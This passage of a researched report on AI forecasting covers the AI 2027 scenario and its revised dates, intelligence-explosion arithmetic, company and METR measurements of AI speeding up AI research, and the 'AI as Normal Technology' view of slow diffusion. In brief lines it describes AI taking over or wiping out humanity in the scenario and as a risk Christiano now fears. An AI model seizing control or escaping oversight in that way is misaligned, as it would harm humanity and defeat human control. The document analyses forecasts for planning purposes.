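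A harsh scoring rule can hide steady progress, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued, but it is often the rule that matters outside a laboratory. An attacker who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to break into a hospital's network has not broken in. The danger can therefore appear suddenly even if the attacker's skill grew smoothly. A security agency that wants warning should test the separate steps as well as the complete attack.

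Later research suggests that scoring does not explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction errors fell below a certain level, even when answers received partial credit. For such tasks, the steps might give no warning either.

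Charlie Snell and colleagues found a partial remedy in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the skill appear earlier. From the results they could predict when models without the extra training would gain the skill, in some cases using models trained with as little as a quarter of the compute needed. At recent rates of growth in computing power, a fourfold gap gives 10 to 12 months of warning, or about five months if efficiency also improves sixfold a year.

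## The AI 2027 scenario and self-accelerating research

A trend line with a fixed doubling time leaves out the possibility that AI will shorten the doubling time by doing AI research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known detailed account of how this could transform the world before 2030. It describes an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration that occurs if AI improves AI research faster than that research gets harder.

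### The scenario and its authors

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027. In a scenario published in August 2021, he got many things wrong but anticipated models that reason step by step, broad export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. His co-authors on AI 2027 include Eli Lifland, who ranks first on RAND's forecasting leaderboard, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

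The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the draft and started again. The team also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how companies and governments might respond. It later added a more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

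AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025 its AI agents are unreliable as personal assistants but already save programmers hours or even days. By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any person. It runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at thirty times human speed. OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as before, because programming is just one part of research. By August the AI is also better than the best human researchers, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent. In one ending it wipes out humanity around 2030, and in the other the company slows down in time to keep control.

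In the AI 2027 scenario, each model is a somewhat better researcher than the last and helps to build the next one sooner, so progress keeps accelerating without any single great leap. Someone who compared only the start and end of 2027 would still see a radical break.

AI 2027's authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for general AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. A person can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think general AI will probably arrive after 2028. Many readers nevertheless took the title as a firm prediction. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the scenario's timeline forecast, expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

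### The revised dates

The authors first moved their dates later, then earlier. Most of their updates concern the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The November 2026 update instead concerns the "superhuman AI researcher". A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

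| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| About December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Brendan Halstead | Automated coder | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 |

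In late 2025, Kokotajlo said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than the scenario. Marcus responded in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, repeating his original verdict that the scenario was "a work of fiction, not a work of science". A new model from Kokotajlo's group put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Within about three months, the group's dates were moving earlier again.

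In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for the change. METR's time horizons had been growing faster than they expected. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he then used, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

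By August the group had another method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extended the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made them twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. On these estimates, the extra speed must grow from 1 to 19 times a programmer's unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

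The result of this method depends heavily on the starting speed-up, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought these figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. But if the true speed-up in August was 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029, a year later.

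The August update also estimated that events had run at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo had put the figure at 65% in February. If the August range held for the whole scenario, its superhuman programmer would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028, and its superintelligence between spring 2028 and early 2029. But people did most of the research during the graded period, so the grading could not test the scenario's central claim that AI will make research much faster.

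### How research could speed itself up

The simplest model of an intelligence explosion assumes that AI does all the research and that an AI company's stock of chips stays the same. Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work that each chip can do. When it doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the next doubling takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

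The result depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. Cumulative effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double efficiency once, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers are available for each doubling as for the last, so the time needed changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1).

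If r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last and takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. In the table, the first doubling takes four months in both cases.

| Efficiency gain so far | Latest doubling, r = 1.2 | Total time, r = 1.2 | Latest doubling, r = 0.8 | Total time, r = 0.8 |
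|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.0 months | 4.0 months | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 4 times | 3.6 months | 7.6 months | 4.8 months | 8.8 months |
| 8 times | 3.2 months | 10.7 months | 5.7 months | 14.4 months |
| 16 times | 2.8 months | 13.6 months | 6.7 months | 21.1 months |
| 64 times | 2.2 months | 18.3 months | 9.5 months | 38.7 months |
| 256 times | 1.8 months | 22.1 months | 13.5 months | 63.4 months |
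| 1,024 times | 1.4 months | 25.1 months | 19.0 months | 98.4 months |

The two cases are less than four months apart after three doublings, but more than six years apart after ten. In the faster case, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 37 months. That is physically impossible, so before then r would have to fall or some other limit would have to slow progress.

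In the slower case, with r at 0.8, algorithmic efficiency improves less than 128 times in four years, which is slower than today's trend. Efficiency has been improving about sixfold a year, doubling every 4.6 months, and at that rate would improve about 1,300 times in four years. Companies have kept up this pace partly by adding people and chips every year, while the model holds the number of chips fixed. A fully automated laboratory might also start with doubling times much shorter than four months, and could then make large gains before it slowed down.

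Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes about 40% less time. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Stockfish has a good record of both effort and results, but chess programming may be a poor guide to AI research as a whole. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

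### What could slow it down

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a larger AI workforce would have to share the same chips. Suppose that doubling the workforce therefore produces only 1.5 times as much research. With r at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency then takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so progress follows the slower case in the table instead of exploding. Some estimates of r may already account for part of this effect.

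Alexander shares some of this doubt about the scenario he helped to write. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his understanding. Nobody has seen how research progresses when talent is far more plentiful than computing power, so it might "fizzle out completely" or "go vertical". He says he cannot fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power would not slow the development of better algorithms.

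Tasks that are hard to automate also limit the speed-up. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be only ten times as fast. The limit would disappear once AI could do the last tenth too, so progress might seem modest until shortly before full automation.

A company also has to train a new model before it can benefit from most improvements. Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their forecasting model in August, which reduced the chance of a very fast explosion. If training takes three months, for example, efficiency can hardly double every six weeks unless training gets faster too.

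Ideas also get harder to find. The number r already includes this effect, but r may fall as researchers approach whatever limits exist. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, notes that growth of this kind in nature usually slows long before it becomes infinite and ends up following an S-curve. The paper adds that nobody knows when that would happen in AI research.

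### What the companies measured in 2026

The leading companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research, but these measure different things and so cannot be ranked.

| Company | What it measured | Result | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of research and development led by Claude under human supervision | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
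| OpenAI | Share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided | 23% in March, 46% in October | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | Whether its AI progress had sped up | No significant speed-up by October | Google DeepMind |
| Anthropic | Pace of capability growth since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier pace | METR, using Anthropic's data |

Anthropic's 26% describes who led the work, not how much faster it went or how good it was. The ratings also come from the same family of models whose contribution they assess. RAND's Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research, governments should rethink any plan that assumes slow progress. Anthropic's figure was about half that level in August, although "led" and "substantially automated" may not mean the same thing.

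OpenAI's 46% figure covers only tasks that staff chose to give to an agent. It excludes the choice of what to study and doesn't measure OpenAI's overall pace. An agent that completes a task nobody urgently needed raises the percentage without speeding up work on the next model.

Counts of code can be even more misleading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* describes a test in which each new model must speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside Anthropic has audited these results,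 which the company published days after filing to sell shares to the public.

Google DeepMind's position seems to have changed within two months. In October it reported that its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The laboratory attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in its organisation. Late that month Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, said that AI was already speeding up training and releases, according to therandomarchivist's *2027*. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

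The two accounts may be compatible. If research gets harder each year, AI could be doing a lot of useful work and still only keep progress on its old trend. Google's progress may also have sped up after it wrote the October report. But Kavukcuoglu gave an executive's judgement, while the October finding came from a measured index, so the index deserves more weight until Google publishes new figures.

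### METR's study of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from outside the companies. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated the overall speed-up at about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the argument that computing power was not the cause, and that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

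Anthropic invited METR to examine whether its AI had reached a threshold the company had set, at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic had said in an August report that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR concluded that the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee commenting on her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

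Outsiders cannot fully check the result, and the 80% estimate is particularly hard to assess. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. METR also warned that its index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period it used for comparison. Either problem would make the acceleration look too large.

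Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them little thought. Even if the answers were accurate, faster individuals would still have to wait for experiments and for one another.

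In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if every technical employee could somehow work four hours in each hour. That speedup would have to apply to meetings and thinking as well as coding, and the author thought such a gain very unlikely.

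The 26% figure and METR's estimate are consistent only if most of the benefit comes from AI assisting people. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, the company would be at most 1.35 times as fast, but METR's estimate implies that AI has made it about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use the models as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

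Anthropic therefore seems to have sped up, probably mainly because of AI. This is evidence of a steeper trend at one company, but it does not show that r is above 1, because people still do much of the research and computing power is still growing. Naam's sceptical argument relies on data from OpenAI and Google, and uses little from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable detail. The cases for and against a strong acceleration are therefore based mostly on different companies.

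### The forecasters who changed their minds

The METR study moved several forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of such a fast pace by November had been less than 4%. Events can be ahead of the scenario on this measure and still be behind it on the broader set of measures the group graded in August.

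All the update's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They used several methods, some of which gave these dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only runs of their model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
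| Extend recent gains in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated work | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of higher productivity | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they depend heavily on the same company's data. The earliest date is the least reliable because it comes from simulations the group had considered very unlikely. When the group also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later. The group published quickly because it thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

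Paul Christiano's change is more striking because he is well known for arguing that the transition would be gradual. According to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now thinks that AI could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also revised his expectations. On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

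Many of these revisions respond to the same study and lack the same evidence, so they are not independent confirmations. Some forecasters were also correcting earlier underestimates. Researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised by the study and changed his forecast less. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

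A government can act before that disagreement is settled. Even a 20 or 30% chance of rapid acceleration would justify preparing now, since plans begun after AI has automated research may have only months to work. But a plan that makes sense only if everything happens in 2027 would fail if one of the bottlenecks proved serious.

### Beyond general AI

Genewein and colleagues consider four ways that general AI could be followed by superintelligence, which they describe as a system more capable than a large organisation of people. Developers could scale up general AI, find a new kind of AI, combine many AI systems into a collective, or let AI improve itself. More than one of these could happen at once, so superintelligence would still be possible if self-improvement failed.

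The paper estimates that each year chips give 1.5 times as much computing power for the same money, investment in them grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply the effective supply of computing power by about 11 a year, which the team rounds down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion.

AI could have large effects even if its best abilities stopped improving. The team conservatively expects the computing cost of a given AI task to fall at least fourfold a year, even if investment does not grow. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Work that only the richest companies can afford today, such as running thousands of agents on a mathematical problem, would become widely available. The team calls this "cognitive industrialization", by analogy with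 the spread of machines in factories. It suggests that people may face a series of large changes rather than one sudden break when general AI arrives.

Alexander's forecasts also separate what AI can do from how quickly people use it. He gave general AI, which he defines as AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs, a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. His median estimate is that AI will surpass the top human geniuses in most fields four years after general AI arrives. But he thinks AI probably won't do half of all knowledge work until about ten years after general AI arrives. So in most of the futures he considers likely, superhuman AI exists before AI of ordinary human ability has spread throughout the economy.

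## The view that AI will change society slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the kind of slow adoption Alexander expects will largely determine how AI changes society. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if its capabilities keep rising quickly.

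"AI as Normal Technology" counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. It argues that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that the history of earlier general-purpose technologies is a better guide to its effects than the idea of a new, superintelligent species. The paper gives no probabilities and presents the outcome it describes as the median one.

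### Four stages with separate speed limits

The argument starts from four stages of technological change. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. In the adoption stage, people and firms decide to use the products. In the last stage, organisations change their procedures and structures to make good use of them, and laws and norms change too. Narayanan gives an example from programming in a set of slides that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*. A language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and people who make simple apps with it are early adopters.

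The second premise is that each stage can move only so fast, and that safety and organisational constraints slow the later ones. A hospital can't rely on a tool that is only usually right, and malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation all restrict how doctors use AI. Users also need time to learn. Reforms that require many parties to agree may take far longer. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the pair's follow-up essay, points out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

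AI also often speeds up work that was not causing the delay. Opposing lawyers compete, so if both sides can draft twice as many documents, their clients may get a longer case instead of a cheaper one.

The third premise is that most of these limits lie outside the AI system, so a better system does not remove them. For example, a more capable model doesn't change liability law. The forecast of slow effects therefore doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers that this was no reason to agree with them, nor would a breakthrough the next day be a reason to disagree. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they wrote that an announcement of general AI, however defined, would have no implications for businesses or policymakers.

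This thesis is hard to test with laboratory results, and most of it has to be judged by how people use AI and what happens to output and jobs. But the pair did make two predictions about AI's abilities. They expect that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that there was no reason for evolution to have brought human forecasting close to the best possible. The pair replied that human ability includes tools, so the fair comparison is with a trained team using simple software, and that extra computation helps far less with elections than with chess.

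### How factories adopted electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is the electrification of factories. The dates below are for the United States and come mostly from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). The figures for 1899 and about 1919 come from the economic historian Paul David (1990).

| Year | Electric power in factories |
|---|---|
| 1882 | Thomas Edison starts selling electric power |
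| 1883 | Probable first use to drive factory machines |
| 1889 | About 0.3% of the capacity for driving machines |
| 1899 | Under 5% |
| About 1919 | About 50% |
| 1929 | 78% |

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The first electric motors replaced the steam engine and left everything else in place. In 1895, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts.

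Some manufacturers then gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Later they put a motor on every machine, which let them arrange the factory around the work instead of the shafts. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David, who says the change took so long largely because the old plants still worked and replacing them was not profitable.

The productivity gains came late but then quickly. By Devine's figures, manufacturing output per hour of labour rose by 12% in the ten years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Electricity was not the only cause, but the timing fits the argument that reorganising production matters more than first buying the technology. Slow diffusion can also end in much faster productivity growth, so a forecast that extended the trend in 1919 would have badly underestimated productivity in the 1920s.

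If AI followed electricity's timetable, starting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it would reach the halfway mark in the late 2050s. That is probably too slow, because factory owners had to replace buildings and heavy machinery, whereas an AI company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion "slightly faster". The history of electricity supports their claim that reorganisation takes time, but it can't show that instant access speeds up diffusion only slightly.

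### How much people use AI

Estimates of AI use differ widely because they count different things.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Population using generative AI within three years, AI Index 2026 | About 53% |
| Employees whose workplace had integrated AI, Gallup, late 2025 | 38% |
| US business establishments using AI, early 2026 | Under 20% |
| Workers using generative AI daily, PwC | 14% |
| Workers using AI agents, PwC | 6% |
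| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The Gallup figure comes from The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (2026), which reports that the figure had hardly changed in three months. The figure for businesses comes from the newsletter essay *AI anxiety*. The results of the global survey by the accounting firm PwC come from Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*.

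The 53% in the first row measures how many people use AI, and can include people who open a chatbot once a month. Narayanan and Kapoor sum up the problem as "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also dismiss ChatGPT's first 100 million users as curious early adopters, and point out that the number had apparently only doubled a year later.

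The fast revenue growth is harder to dismiss, because people rarely keep paying for something they don't use. But the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July 2026 is less than a thousandth of annual world output, so the effect on the whole economy could still be small.

### Output and jobs

In a survey by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, 80% of firms said that AI had had no effect on their productivity or employment, according to The Indian Express. A rough calculation suggests that this is because AI still saves little working time overall. If AI saves a quarter of the time on the 5.7% of tasks in which people use it, and those tasks take an average amount of time, it frees about 1.4% of working time. If AI assisted with 18% of working hours in 2030, as the median expert on the LEAP panel expects, the same rate of saving would free 4.5%. Spread over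 five years, this increase is only about 0.6 percentage points a year. The gain could be much larger if AI began to do whole tasks unaided.

*AI anxiety* gives two further reasons for a delay. Firms must spend on data, training and new procedures before they benefit, which can lower measured output at first. As AI makes some services cheaper, people also spend more of their income on things like health care and education, where output depends more on human time. Even very large gains in a few industries may therefore raise total productivity only moderately.

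The evidence on jobs is disputed. According to Axios, a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause. But April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release, too early for many firms to have reorganised around it, so something else probably started the decline.

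Erik Brynjolfsson, who served on the 2016 Stanford panel, and two Stanford colleagues studied US payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average, but had no measurable effect on pay or hours in any of the 11 occupations studied.

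Both findings could be right. The Danish surveys ended in 2024 and covered workers of all ages, so an effect that fell mainly on new graduates might hardly change the averages. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, the first effects on total employment will be small, but people starting out in fields such as programming will be severely affected. That would still fit a gradual transition.

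### Resilience instead of restricted access

Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy advice partly on the four stages. If AI does good or harm only when people deploy it, governments can intervene at many points after a company develops a new capability. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, over nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands.

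*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) argues against trying to keep AI capabilities scarce. Nuclear nonproliferation has been at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, since the main methods are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep capabilities scarce, a government would have to restrict these models, license new releases and tighten its controls as the technology became cheaper. If one breakthrough then made powerful models easy to train, a country that had relied on scarcity would have few other defences.

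Resilience measures act closer to the point of harm. Governments could pay experts to find flaws in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids, and could screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help against attacks made with or without AI. The pair do not oppose every restriction. They consider US export controls on chips a modest measure, and think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

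In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner reaches a similar conclusion, though she is more pessimistic about the risks. She accepts that misuse of advanced AI could kill thousands or millions of people, but thinks a serious attempt at nonproliferation would fail and damage freedom.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience is hard to put into practice. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US government has so far provided little of any of these. Issuing an executive order aimed at a few AI companies is much easier.

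### Harm without wide adoption

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the pair's argument about jobs but not their argument about safety. An attacker has no procedures to reorganise and no regulator to satisfy. An AI model found the attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, and a criminal with a similar tool could move just as fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers can skip the slow stages. Their case for safety therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They point out that automatic tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and that anyone could download them. Defenders gained more from these tools, partly because they had better access to their own systems. To carry out a biological attack, an attacker with a model's advice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

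The history of software security is encouraging, but the pair admit that it included a period when teenagers could bring down major websites. Their own thesis creates a larger problem. If hospitals and small public agencies are slow to adopt AI, they will probably be slow to adopt the defences too, while attackers are not slow to adopt AI. Slow diffusion is therefore a reason to start building resilience early, and perhaps to delay the release of the most dangerous capabilities while slower institutions catch up.

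### AI that speeds up its own adoption

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, disputes the premise that advanced AI will spread slowly. AI agents can already do some of the work of connecting a firm's software and rewriting its procedures, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them. An AI that could learn a job as a new employee does would require even less reorganisation, because firms already know how to take on staff.

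This objection is strong where skilled work, such as programming and training, slows adoption. It is weaker where adoption is slowed by limits people want, such as clinical trials and a doctor's legal responsibility. Adoption may therefore become much faster in lightly regulated office work than in medicine. In early 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the spread of AI had felt "sort of surprisingly slow" given what was possible.

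An AI company can also use its own models as soon as they work, so all four stages may happen inside one company. The pace at Anthropic roughly doubled, by METR's estimate, while most other firms had hardly changed. *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as a central difference from AI 2027, in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers can improve AI only through feedback from real use, which limits how far a laboratory can get by itself. Even if AI did improve itself, they argue, superintelligence would not follow, because better technical design cannot overcome the external limits. But they also wrote in 2025 that self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

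### Agreement with the authors of AI 2027

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three AI 2027 authors. The article describes eleven points of agreement. Several depend on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

| Both sides agreed | They still disagreed about |
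|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists | Whether current methods are leading there |
| AI may soon match experts on most existing tests | How much those scores reveal about real jobs |
| AI may still fail at tasks like booking a flight in 2029 | Whether developers will fix this within ten years |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will soon follow |
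| Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI act on human values | Whether other controls would hold against superhuman AI |
| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether an explosion is likely at all |

They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade, and that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They supported independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They thought AI's spread through the economy was generally good, partly because people learn about its risks by using it.

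Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem ten months after the article appeared. Both also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and the three AI 2027 authors' median dates were then 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later their group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the two sides may now disagree about the next two years as well as the distant future.

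### The position in November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position and announced STABL, a research organisation to develop it. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from disruption.

The clearest change is about self-improvement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said they didn't discuss it much and thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it. Kapoor and colleagues now take it seriously and plan to test for it regularly. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and write that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". This is compatible with the 2025 essay, which said that drastic policy would not be needed to keep AI under control, because controlling AI is a separate problem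 from adapting to it. But Kapoor and colleagues now call for governments to do much more.

Their central claim is still that the pace of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than capability does. Narayanan told the magazine Persuasion in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026) that the transformation would take decades. They now see these limits as something to reform as well as a reason for patience. For example, if AI finds promising drugs quickly but clinical trials remain slow, they want to know whether regulators could speed up testing without making it less safe.

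Narayanan and Kapoor also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that agents produced. METR's tests that month suggested the same, but its study of Anthropic suggests that AI can accelerate research before it can do all of it. If reviewers begin to accept the agents' papers, Narayanan and Kapoor's caveat about self-improvement will be much harder to set aside.

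## How governments plan for both possibilities

Officials can't wait for researchers to agree whether AI will speed up its own development, because a new law or retraining scheme can take years to put in place. In 2026 two public bodies each described several possible futures for AI up to 2030, so that ministries could test their plans against each one.

### The OECD's four paths

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four paths for AI progress in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. They reviewed evidence up to October 2025 and interviewed nine experts, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They also extended METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, starting from GPT-5's 50% time horizon of 137 minutes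 and varying only what happens to the doubling time.

| Path | What AI can do in 2030 | Doubling time | Software task at 50% success, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Tasks of a few hours, with a lot of human help | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours |
| Slows | Well-defined tasks of hours or days | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Continues | Many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Seven months throughout | 24 days |
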